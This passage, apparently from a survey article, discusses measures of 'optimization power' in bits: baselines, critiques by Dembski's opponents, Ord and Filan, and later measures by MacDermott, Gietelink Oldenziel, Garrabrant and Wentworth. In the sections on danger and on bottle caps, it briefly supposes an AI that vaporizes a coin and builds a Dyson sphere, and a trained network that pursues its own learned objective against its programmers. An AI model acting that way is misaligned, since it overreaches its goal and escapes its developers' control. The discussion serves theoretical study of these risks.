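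Many systems call for both kinds of analysis. A chess program that picks the best of 30 legal moves scores 4.9 bits against a random choice, and that baseline leaves little room for dispute. But the program also has to win a game against an opponent, and each move changes what it can do next. Its score for winning depends on what it is assumed to do without its skill, such as play random legal moves or play like a beginner. Tyler's objection applies even to pure selection, because the printer's digit limit is explicit and still changes the score.

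Demski later returned to the problem with Yudkowsky's example of the friend who drives a passenger to the airport. The natural baseline, in which the friend turns at random at each junction, differs from what the passenger believes. She expects to reach the airport whichever way he turns next, because she believes he is driving her there. If she thinks arrival is 99% likely, using her actual beliefs as the baseline gives him 0.01 bits. To get a figure like the coin-tossing driver's 20 bits, she has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping everything else she knows about cars and streets.

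Demski accepted that it is often clear how to do this. But he doubted that anybody could write a general procedure for it without first having a way to detect agents, since forgetting an agent requires drawing a boundary around it. He concluded that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one. This makes a high score less promising as a way to discover unknown optimizers, but it isn't a problem when the agent is already known.

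### Whether the score describes the world or the observer

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the argument about surprise led to one about the baseline. One reader felt that optimization power, unlike length, seems to depend on the observer's picture of objects rather than on the objects themselves. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley, California, and hard in a desert, but if the baseline treats all states of the world as equally likely, the taco scores the same in both places. Giving it a baseline probability of, say, 1/4 in Berkeley and 1/4,096 in the desert corrects this, with scores of 2 and 12 bits, but someone must already know how rare tacos are in deserts. The reader argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", because it is close to knowing which tasks are hard, which is what the measure had to explain.

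Altair defended the measure on the grounds that Yudkowsky intended it as a direct application of Bayesian reasoning, in which every judgement starts from a prior. On this view, a score requires a prior just as surprise requires an expectation. This answers the charge that the measure fails by its own standards, but it doesn't help someone who wants a fact about the robot that holds regardless of what anyone expected.

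The person who had proposed the robot example said instead that the robot's 11 bits compare the actual world with a counterfactual one. A critic replied that counterfactuals exist only in the mind, and that the gap between them and the actual world should shrink as one learns more. But learning more can also widen the gap. The robot's score for a Tuesday falls to almost nothing if the builder learns that a cleaner comes on most Tuesdays, but it rises if he learns that nobody else has a key.

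The proposer also offered to replace the imagined worlds with a controlled experiment as the baseline. An experimenter would set up a messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set up the room the same way and record what happens without it. The score then depends much less on who measures it, since two observers who watch the same trials will count the same number of tidy rooms. The experiment is impractical for large scores. At 11 bits, one would expect a tidy room without the robot about once in 2,000 trials, and at 100 bits about once in 10<sup>30</sup>.

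The experimenter must also choose how the repeated trials vary. If the room were exactly the same each time and physics were deterministic, the trial without the robot would always end the same way. The baseline probability of a tidy room would be either 1 or 0, and a robot that tidied it would score either zero or infinitely many bits. A score such as 11 bits therefore requires genuine chance, ignorance of the details, or deliberate variation between trials. Once the variation is fixed, the score is a fact about the world, but another experimenter could reasonably vary the trials differently and get a different score.

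### Dembski's "specified complexity"

The same difficulty had already come up in a dispute about evolution. William Dembski, an American mathematician and theologian, advocates intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of a designer. He defines the information in an event as its surprisal in bits. An event has "specified complexity" if it is very improbable and also fits a pattern that one could describe independently of the event. His strictest threshold for improbability is a probability of 10<sup>−150</sup>, or about 500 bits. Dembski argues that specified complexity reliably indicates an intelligent cause and that evolution can't generate it.

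In one version of Dembski's theory, the pattern consists of all outcomes that reach some threshold on a chosen function, the same form as Yudkowsky's target region. His example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who set the ballot order and put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. Of the 2<sup>41</sup> possible sequences, 42 put the Democrats first at least 40 times. If Caputo had tossed a fair coin, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the Democrats would be 42/2<sup>41</sup>, which corresponds to 35.6 bits. The result's optimization power is also 35.6 bits for a process that prefers as many Democratic first places as possible.

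The two men draw different conclusions from such numbers. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimization process, so in his view a high score need not come from a mind. But a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* joked that he had given the intelligent-design movement a new argument that a universe highly optimized for life must have an optimizer.

The sharpest criticism of Dembski's measure concerns its baseline. Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, ask "probability with respect to what distribution?" They found that Dembski sometimes calculates probability from the known or supposed causes of an event and sometimes treats all possibilities as equally likely. He tends to treat them as equally likely when he already believes an intelligent agent was involved.

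Dembski uses both methods on a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which starts from random letters and reaches a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", by repeated mutation and selection. The line has 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space, so there are 27<sup>28</sup> possible strings. If they are all equally likely, the result contains 133 bits. But the program is certain to reach the line eventually, so given the program as the cause, the result contains zero bits. Dembski uses the zero-bit result to argue that evolutionary algorithms can't create true complexity, but elsewhere in the same book he uses the figure from the uniform distribution for the same phrase.

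Elsberry and Shallit also examine a signal of 1,000 binary digits that encodes prime numbers, which Dembski adapted from the film *Contact*. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the signal contains 1,000 bits. If the source emits each digit as often as it appears in the signal, it contains 158 bits. If the source picks 24 primes at random from those below 100, it contains 111 bits. Only the 1,000-bit figure exceeds Dembski's threshold, and nothing in the signal shows which baseline is right.

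They trace the uniform choice to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes warned that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions", as the two scores for the square illustrate. Dembski advises erring on the side of including more possibilities, which has the same effect as adding digits to Armstrong's printer. Elsberry and Shallit apply this advice to the function that counts how many letters of a string match the *Hamlet* line. If this function were chosen at random from all functions that give each string a whole number from 0 to 28, it would contain about 5.8 × 10<sup>40</sup> bits, although a few dozen characters of code are enough to write it.

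Much of this criticism also applies to optimization power when someone uses a high score as evidence of an optimizer. The choice of baseline hardly affects that inference for a Toyota Corolla, since neither iron ore in the ground nor randomly arranged atoms would turn into a car, but it matters a great deal for a snowflake. Elsberry and Shallit imagine a pane of glass divided into tiny cells, each equally likely to hold a water molecule or not. The symmetry of an ice crystal would be extremely improbable on that baseline, but water forms such crystals whenever conditions are right.

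To reveal optimizers, a baseline therefore has to include everything that physics does without one, and nobody has a complete list. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell detected radio pulses from space that arrived every 1.337 seconds, a pattern that random noise would almost never produce. Her team considered an intelligent source and half-jokingly named the signal LGM-1, for "little green men". They dropped the idea after finding similar signals from widely separated parts of the sky, and astronomers now attribute the pulses to spinning neutron stars.

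## Why optimization power is not effort, difficulty or intelligence

Even if everyone accepts the same baseline, a high score doesn't show that a result was hard to achieve. The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, using two problems whose solutions are strings of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so each scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings meet that condition, so a song scores fewer bits. But a few lines of code can solve the first problem almost instantly, while the second takes far more work.

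Ord also asked about a string that encodes the solution to a large travelling salesman problem, the shortest route through a set of cities. If only two strings are correct, perhaps one for each direction of travel, the solution gets the same score as a string of zeros of the same length, even though nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest route in every case. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* made the same point with subtraction and logic puzzles. Suppose one program has to find the 100-digit binary number that gives a certain total when added to another number, and a second has to find the one combination of 100 true-or-false values that makes a long logical formula true. Both programs score 100 bits, although the first only has to subtract.

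Yudkowsky replied that Ord's first problem is the harder of the two for a searcher who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one is right. People find it easy because they immediately think of a short program that solves it, and they don't notice any effort in inventing that program. A mind that couldn't see the pattern but found it easy to sing MP3s would judge the two problems differently. He concluded that "impressiveness" is more complicated than optimization power, and that defining it requires a lot of information about humans. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he wrote that people who see an obvious program for solving many problems are impressed only once, by the writing of the program. Deep Blue's programmers had to write it only once, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game.

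Another reader pointed out that this reply depends on a tester that answers only "good" or "bad". If the tester also reports how close a string is, for example by counting the matching pairs of neighbouring bits, Ord's first problem becomes easy again. Flipping every bit from some position onward changes only one pair, so a searcher can correct the pairs one at a time and finish within 10 million tests. Random guessing would take about 2<sup>9,999,999</sup>. The target is the same size with either tester, but the searcher learns more from each test when the tester reports closeness.

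The shape of the search space matters for the same reason. One commenter compared a landscape with a single hill to one with many. A climber who always walks uphill will reach the top of the single hill, but may get stuck on a low hill when there are many. If the highest point is equally rare in both landscapes, reaching it gets the same score. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't trying to describe a space relative to one way of searching it, because a problem that is easy for one mind may be too hard for another. Even a smooth slope is easier for some searchers than for others. Natural selection moves along it in small steps, while a human can calculate the gradient and leap ahead.

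Under this reply, the score remains a comparison with random guessing, but it doesn't measure difficulty for a searcher who knows something about the problem or learns from failed attempts, as almost every real searcher does. Tim Tyler remarked that in everyday life the size of a target often indicates how hard it is to hit, but that in optimization much depends on the surrounding landscape.

### Dividing by resources

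The formula also ignores time and equipment. A program that tries every possibility and reports the best one gets the highest possible score, provided it can run long enough. Tyler complained that the measure gives the highest score to "a brain-dead algorithm". *How to measure optimisation power* replies that deadlines count indirectly, because they affect the outcome. For example, if somebody will destroy an AI after a year unless it has produced something, an exhaustive search still running by then scores zero.

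Tyler answered that the same algorithm would then score differently depending on whether it ran for ten minutes or ten years. For example, a program that tests a million random candidates a second and keeps the best one averages about 30 bits after ten minutes and 49 bits after ten years. The author accepted this and said that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm on its own.

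In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, so that intelligence is *efficient* optimization. He recalled a senior AI researcher who proposed measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, which Yudkowsky thought mistook resources for achievements. By Yudkowsky's standard evolution is stupid, even though it produced butterflies and humans can't yet build one, because it has used vastly more time and material than human engineers. He later expanded the definition to "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires skill in many areas and so excludes a machine that can only play chess.

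Muehlhauser and Salamon adopted the definition in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), a chapter on whether AI might improve itself far beyond the human level. Muehlhauser used it again in *What is Intelligence?* (2013) and acknowledged that it was imprecise. By "optimization power" he meant an agent's ability to achieve goals across a range of environments, which is closer to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence than to a number of bits.

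Dividing bits by the resources used works badly because bits are logarithmic. When the random search runs for ten years instead of ten minutes, it performs about 526,000 times as many tests but scores only 19 more bits. Its bits per test therefore fall by a factor of about 320,000, although the program hasn't changed. In Yudkowsky's example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The quotients are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to get from 40 bits to 80, whereas the second mind needed only twice as many operations as the first.

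A reader also objected that efficiency isn't what people usually mean by intelligence. If a supercomputer thinks like a third grader and a phone thinks like a second grader, most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, even if the phone uses a thousandth of the resources.

Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense and suggested using a *production function* instead, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. One can then ask how much output would rise with a little more of one input, such as computing time, if everything else stayed the same. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to combine very different tasks and inputs into a few totals, and to decide which features count as "intelligence". Researchers have studied how people's output varies with IQ, but he didn't know how to extend this to arbitrary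 systems. He still considered the production function far closer to reality than Yudkowsky's division.

Yudkowsky replied that economists mostly measure interchangeable goods, while an intelligent system may produce something unique, such as a hypothesis or a new drug design. Two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one. People can use market prices to value unique things, but somebody has to work out those prices, and "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". A creative system might also skip the intermediate steps assumed in a production function, or replace money with something else.

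An observer can't reliably infer the value of resources from a mind's own choices either. If the mind trades two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory may be worth twice as much, or the mind may be using its processors half as well as it could.

Yudkowsky conceded that "divide by total resources" was handwaving, and that he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*. One mind would rank above another if it did better with the same resources, but some pairs would have no ranking, such as a fast mind that needs a lot of memory and a slow one that needs little. Human engineers would still rank above evolution, since he believed that with 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments they would far surpass biology. But a partial ordering wouldn't give him the single number he had wanted for intelligence.

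### Kings, passwords and workshops

Hanson pointed to another gap between the score and intelligence when he asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power. Armstrong later gave the example of an idiot king, who has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Likewise, a naive search program running on computers all over the internet has more optimization power than a much better program on Colossus, a British codebreaking machine from the 1940s. Armstrong didn't consider this a drawback, because he wanted to measure how powerful a system is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances. But it means the score can't be used to measure intelligence.

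One possible fix is to compare agents only when both can take the same actions. The king then loses his advantage over the peasant, who can give the same orders. IQ tests do something similar by giving everyone the same time and no calculator.

It doesn't handle another reader's example, in which a village idiot has learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Einstein could type the same password, but he doesn't know it, so the idiot can now achieve more than he can. Nobody would say that the idiot had become more intelligent. Excluding this case would require giving both men the same knowledge, but it's hard to say how much knowledge to equalize, since much of an engineer's ability also consists of things he has learned.

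A person's surroundings can change the score just as much. A commenter on *Optimization* thought he could build some sort of motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he might manage only a litter or a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" instead of "optimizers". Building a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science, though a good deal of the effort comes at the end. Crediting the plant to this whole process is reasonable, but it doesn't separate the engineers' ability from what they inherited.

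A brilliant AI might run on an isolated computer that cannot affect anything outside. It would not steer the world at all, and some readers thought it absurd that it would therefore not count as intelligent. Another reader asked how anybody could distinguish such a machine from an inert metal box, and someone else joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player that could not communicate. The AI differs from the box and the tree in what it would do if somebody connected it. The score describes an outcome that has occurred, so it can miss intelligence, which is an ability that a system may never get to use.

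### One bit and a Dyson sphere

The score is also a poor guide to danger. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless investigation into whether the coin is really gone. Without the AI, the chance of a result other than heads would have been about one half, so the AI scores about one bit. Its other effects don't count because it has no preferences about them.

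The score might be higher under Yudkowsky's method for plans, which ranks them by expected utility. Very few plans would make the AI as certain about the coin, so this one could score many bits. But the extra bits would measure how rare such certainty is among possible plans. A harmless plan that gave the same certainty would get the same score.

Armstrong gave a milder example of a low score that is a poor guide to danger. One AI wants to compose a brilliant sonnet, and an otherwise identical AI wants to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. If only the first succeeds, it has more optimization power. Armstrong thought the second was plausibly more dangerous because it might, for instance, use enormous resources trying to get there.

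High scores can be just as misleading. *How to measure optimisation power* argues that there is no reason to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that such cases reflect the problem, not a fault in the AI. If half of all solutions already have a 99% chance of success, another 100 bits can add at most one percentage point. Anyone estimating how much an AI could change the world still needs to know what the extra bits achieve.

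These cases weaken Yudkowsky's claim that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is enough to discuss dangerous AI. The claim is still plausible if "powerful" refers to what an AI *could* achieve. An AI that can build a Dyson sphere to check on a coin could also achieve many other things, which would give people reason to fear it. The one bit it scores on its actual goal doesn't measure that wider ability.

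### Bottle caps and livers

In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan asked whether a definition based on outcomes can identify optimizers. He worried that programmers might create optimizers without realizing it. For example, they might use an automated search to find a neural network that earns high rewards in some environment. The network might itself choose actions by searching for whatever scores well on its own measure, which has so far closely tracked the programmers' reward. Once in use, it could steer the world somewhere they didn't want. Filan therefore wanted a definition that someone could check by examining a program, without running it.

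His best-known counterexample, which he credited to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill. If an open bottle had a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being full after a certain time, a cap that kept it full would score 10 bits under a preference for keeping the water inside. But the cap is a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in, and it isn't optimizing anything.

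Filan acknowledged that Yudkowsky's full account excludes the cap, as it excludes a coin that always lands heads, because one can describe the cap more simply as a rigid object, without mentioning a goal. Filan was uncomfortable with this defence because it could also exclude real optimizers. He thought a program that searches for good solutions in a flawed but completely predictable way should still count as an optimizer.

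Filan's second example was his own liver, which is too complex for such a simple description. If it stopped working, he would die and earn no more money, and he could hardly imagine a change to it that would make him much richer. By the outcome test, the liver seems to optimize his bank balance. Filan thought it made more sense to say that the liver removes toxins and makes proteins, even though that description predicts its behaviour less precisely. Another commenter raised a similar problem with planets, whose paths minimize a quantity physicists call *action* better than any path he could have suggested. He asked whether the law that describes this is "infinitely intelligent".

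One reader suggested that caps and livers are products of real optimizers (human designers and natural selection), and that the definition should only identify things "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan replied that this definition would also suggest that the Earth's crust is downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader proposed looking at how a system copes with obstacles. An ordinary cap stays on only in favourable conditions, while a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms would stay on even when people tried hard to remove it.

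Flint (2020) developed this second idea in *The ground of optimization*, defining an optimizing system as one that moves from a wide range of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so after a disturbance. A capped bottle of water does not meet this definition because it only keeps the water where it is, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. A person earning money is part of an optimizing system that also includes the rest of the economy. Flint thought it was a mistake to ask whether the person's liver is the part doing the optimizing, just as it would be a mistake to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

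This handles both of Filan's examples, but it also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system. It doesn't provide the test of internal workings that Filan wanted, and he wrote in a later review of his post that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one. This is less of a problem for measuring optimization, because one can measure how much a bottle cap improves the odds of keeping the water in the bottle without calling the cap an optimizer.

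### Bostrom's use of the phrase

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "optimization power" in a different sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant the design effort that people or machines put into making a system more intelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives his equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Recalcitrance* is how strongly a system resists improvement. Bostrom considered organizations highly recalcitrant because people put vast effort into improving them, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. If a hundred engineers spend a year trying to improve a chess program and fail completely, they have exerted a lot of optimization power in Bostrom's sense but none in Yudkowsky's, at least if the program would have been just as good without them.

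The equation is part of Bostrom's argument that AI could improve very quickly. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, each gain in intelligence increases the effort available for the next. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) examines a simple version in which effort is a fixed outside contribution plus an amount proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises steadily with intelligence, growth approaches a constant rate and there is no explosion.

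Benthall noted that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. Yudkowsky's bits can't serve as the unit for optimization power, because the number of bits a designer achieves already depends on how hard the system was to improve. Dividing that number by recalcitrance would count the difficulty twice.

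## Attempts to improve the measure since 2012

A preference ordering is enough to score a finished result, but it is inadequate when results are uncertain because it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Stuart Armstrong showed the problem in 2012 with eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, whose utilities match their numbers. Reaching X6 for certain scores 2 bits. An even gamble between X4 (1 bit) and X7 (3 bits) also averages 2 bits. If the utility of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than X6, but both options still score 2 bits because no state has changed rank. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, X6 becomes nearly twice as good as the gamble, and the scores still don't change.

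Armstrong considered counting every gamble as a separate outcome. Suppose there are only two basic outcomes, and every probability of getting the better one is equally likely under the baseline. A process that gets the better outcome with probability q then scores −log<sub>2</sub>(1 − q) bits, which is 1 bit when q is 1/2 and 2 bits when q is 3/4. A process certain to get it scores infinitely many bits, because the gambles that match certainty have a total probability of zero. Keeping the averaging rule as well would also give infinitely many bits to a gamble with a 10<sup>−1000</sup> chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, although nearly every other gamble is better.

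A commenter replied that nobody achieves complete certainty in practice, and that averaging is unnecessary if the gambles are ranked directly by expected utility. This ranking works, but it needs numerical utilities, as does Yudkowsky's method for scoring plans. Armstrong also disliked listing gambles as separate outcomes, because for a Bayesian a gamble only expresses uncertainty about which ordinary outcome will occur.

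The averaging rule can even give the worse of two options a higher score. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Reaching the middle outcome for certain scores log<sub>2</sub>(3/2), or 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good, and its expected utility is 3. A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 2, but its average score is half of log<sub>2</sub>3, or 0.79 bits. The baseline itself has an expected utility of 2.33 and an average score of 0.72 bits. The coin flip therefore scores highest of the three, even though it leaves the agent worse off than no optimization at all.

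### The conditions of 2023

This example comes from *Optimisation Measures*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researchers Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. They hoped to derive a measure of optimization from a short list of properties it should have, as Claude Shannon had done for information.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, they had already tried a direct repair. It replaces the share of baseline *probability* on outcomes at least as good as x with the share of baseline *expected utility*, counted from the worst outcome upward:

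OP<sub>u</sub>(x) = −log<sub>2</sub> [ Σ<sub>y ⪰ x</sub> P(y)(u(y) − u<sub>min</sub>) / Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y)(u(y) − u<sub>min</sub>) ]

Here u(y) is the utility of outcome y, and u<sub>min</sub> is the lowest utility in the space. In the three-outcome example, the middle outcome now scores zero bits and the coin flip scores 0.40 bits, so the order is still wrong.

The repair also lets impossible outcomes change the scores, which they shouldn't. Suppose someone adds a fourth outcome with a utility of minus a million and no chance of happening. The middle outcome's score rises from zero to 0.58 bits and the best outcome's from 0.81 to 1.58. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that an outcome like this could push scores arbitrarily low, but by their formula the scores return to Yudkowsky's original values.

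They then set out seven conditions for a measure that compares a baseline with the probabilities an action produces:

- **Continuity.** Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- **Invariance under translation.** So does adding the same number to all of them.
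- **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- **Strict monotonicity.** An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- **Convex-linearity.** An agent who picks one of two actions at random gets the weighted average of their scores.
- **Interesting and not weird.** The measure should offer insight that expected utility doesn't, and shouldn't depend on oddities such as the impossible outcome.

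Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the two invariance conditions, because changing the scale of utility doesn't change the ranking, and it satisfies convex-linearity because it is an average. It fails the other three formal conditions, including continuity. If the worst outcome's utility rises slowly from 0 to 3, the middle outcome's score stays at 0.58 bits until the two outcomes tie, then drops immediately to zero.

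MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that any measure satisfying the first six conditions must have the form

OP(a) = (E<sub>a</sub>[u] − E<sub>P</sub>[u]) / s

E<sub>a</sub>[u] is the expected utility after action a, E<sub>P</sub>[u] is the expected utility under the baseline, and s is a positive unit that can depend on the baseline and the utilities but not on the action. If s is the gap between the best and worst utilities, the middle outcome scores (3 − 2.33)/4, or 0.17, and the coin flip scores −0.08. The order is now right, but the measure is just expected utility with a new zero and unit.

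The proof starts from convex-linearity, which means that an action's score is the average of some score for individual outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that these outcome scores rank all gambles exactly as utility does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two numerical scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a shift and a positive multiplier. The condition on zero fixes the shift, leaving only the multiplier free.

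MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called their result moderately strong evidence against satisfying all seven conditions, not a disproof, because a clever choice of multiplier might still make the measure interesting. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion had suggested one candidate, which was to divide by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of an agent's options. The score would then measure how far the chosen option is above the average one, much as IQ measures how far a person is above the average test-taker.

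One reader questioned strict monotonicity. Suppose someone wants to maximize his income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it must get the higher score, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. One of the two replied that they might want to give credit only for *useful* optimization. If a robber neither enjoys robbery nor makes much money from it, his success isn't very impressive as a way of getting what he wants. The disagreement is about the purpose of the measure, which mathematics alone can't settle.

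### The smallest change that does as well

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel chose to give up convex-linearity, following a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents. Garrabrant starts from a measure of *disturbance*, meaning how far an action moves the world from its baseline regardless of anyone's goals. An action's optimization power is then the smallest disturbance that would produce at least as high an expected utility:

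OP(a) = min D<sub>KL</sub>(P ‖ P′), over all P′ with E<sub>P′</sub>[u] ≥ E<sub>a</sub>[u]

D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy. It equals Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x) log<sub>2</sub>(P(x)/P′(x)) and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain gets credit only for the small disturbance that would have been enough for that gain. For actions that lower expected utility, a counterpart formula gives a negative score based on the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline level.

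In the three-outcome example, the baseline gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The nearest distribution with an expected utility of 3 gives the worst outcome 1/6, the middle one 1/3 and the best one 1/2. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.14 bits, which is the score for reaching the middle outcome with certainty. The coin flip scores slightly below zero.

| Measure | Middle outcome for certain | Coin flip between worst and best |
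|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's optimization power | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Utility-weighted version | 0 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Rescaled expected utility | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0.14 bits | −0.02 bits |

Garrabrant's measure satisfies the first five conditions but not convex-linearity. It can therefore score only a whole distribution of results, and it has no scores for individual outcomes to average. This is like having Shannon's entropy without the information content of a single message.

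Garrabrant's measure also gives infinitely many bits to an agent who guarantees the best outcome, because the divergence is infinite whenever P′ rules out an outcome the baseline allows. Swapping the two distributions in the formula removes this problem. Guaranteeing the best outcome then scores 1.58 bits, the same as in Yudkowsky's measure, and guaranteeing the middle one scores 0.12. *Optimisation Measures* allows other definitions of disturbance, so the basic idea does not require the infinite version. Like the original, Garrabrant's measure needs a baseline, and it does not specify how to combine scores over a series of actions.

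### Utility as description length

Utility can also be related to bits through codes. John Wentworth (2021) pointed out in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that choosing actions to maximize expected utility is equivalent to choosing them to minimize the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a suitable code.

An efficient code describes each state in as many bits as its surprisal, so likely states get short descriptions. Wentworth imagines a model of the world, M<sub>2</sub>, that assigns high probability to whatever the agent wants, whether or not it is likely to happen. An agent who wants a house uses a code with a short description for "there is a house" and longer ones for piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

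With logarithms in base 2, the translation is

P(x | M<sub>2</sub>) = 2<sup>αu(x)</sup> / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α can be any positive number. Taking logarithms shows that the description of x is log<sub>2</sub>Z − αu(x) bits long. For the utilities 0, 3 and 4 with α = 1, the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The middle outcome for certain therefore takes 1.64 bits. The coin flip, whose expected utility is one unit lower, takes an average of 2.64 bits, which is one bit more.

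Expected length is also the sum of the entropy of the actual results and their KL divergence from M<sub>2</sub>, so an agent can shorten the description by making the world more predictable or by making it more like the model. In this example the divergence is 1.64 bits for both options, and the extra bit for the coin flip is its entropy. When entropy can't change, as in some problems in thermodynamics, the agent can shorten the description only by making the world more like the model. MacDermott noted in a comment that the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the same translation in his theory of *active inference*, in which agents act to bring about the observations they expect.

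The equivalence gives gambles the right order, but it doesn't provide an absolute measure of optimization. If we multiply all the utilities by ten and keep α fixed, the middle outcome beats the coin flip by ten bits instead of one, although the agent's preferences are the same. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* puts it, the extra bits are just extra units of utility. Wentworth noted that there is a family of suitable models, one for each value of α.

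A reader also objected to treating optimization as a narrowing of possibilities. Suppose the world has 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely states, and someone dislikes a random quarter of them and likes all the others equally. Getting what he wants reduces uncertainty about the world from 100 bits to 99.58, however much he hates the states he avoids. Wentworth considered this a strength, since someone so easy to please needs little optimization and barely interferes with what others want.

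The reader then imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall with a hundred cubbyholes. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another in the top row. Both goals narrow the possible arrangements equally, but the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy matters because people could use it elsewhere, so the calculation should include the rest of the world. The reader wasn't convinced, because the same energy could turn one huge stone die or a thousand small dice, and the two results narrow the possibilities by very different amounts.

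### The case for keeping orderings

Alex Altair had already tried to use utilities in his 2012 post *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, which tentatively divided the rate at which expected utility rises by expected utility itself. The result doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but it still depends on the arbitrary choice of zero. In the three-outcome example, moving from the baseline to the middle outcome is a gain of 29%. Adding 10 to every utility reduces that gain to 5%, although no preference has changed. *What is optimization power, formally?* later called the attempt promising but inconclusive.

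Altair eventually decided that optimization doesn't need utilities. In his view, a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering, and an agent is more specific because it has to choose among actions with uncertain results. Suppose the states are A < B < C < D < E, and an agent must choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which is better. If the states are evenly spaced in utility, the two gambles have the same expected utility, and a slight increase in the utility of E makes the second one better.

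Natural selection doesn't choose between gambles. Mutations occur, and some of the organisms die. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, doesn't compare gambles either. It repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers in whatever direction reduces an error. On this view, a measure of optimization isn't faulty for failing to rank gambles, since gambles matter only to agents.

Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott were sympathetic, but the discussion produced a possible counterexample. A ball rolling down a hill may end up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. Those frequencies could serve as numerical weights even though the ball isn't an agent. But using them to judge how well the ball optimizes would be circular, because they come from the ball's own behaviour.

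*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes a difficulty that arises even without gambles. When a system's state rises and falls over time, an ordering provides no average, only positions such as the lowest or middle rank. Scoring an agent by its lowest rank would reward it for preventing decline rather than for achieving anything. The post suggests converting ranks into bits, as Altair does, since bits can be averaged. But that brings back the original problem. A system that spends half its time in the worst of the three states and half in the best would average 0.79 bits, more than one that stays in the middle state.

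Altair's ordering-based tools also correct for changes that would have happened anyway. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* compares a system's gain in bits with the average gain from a set of other starting conditions. For example, under an ordering that ranks full bottles of water highest, if open bottles typically lose 4 bits in a month and a capped bottle loses none, the capped bottle has 4 bits of *counterfactual optimization*.

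### Scoring agents across environments

Some researchers avoid the problem of gambles by scoring an agent's general behaviour instead of its results on one occasion. The best-known example is older than Yudkowsky's posts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

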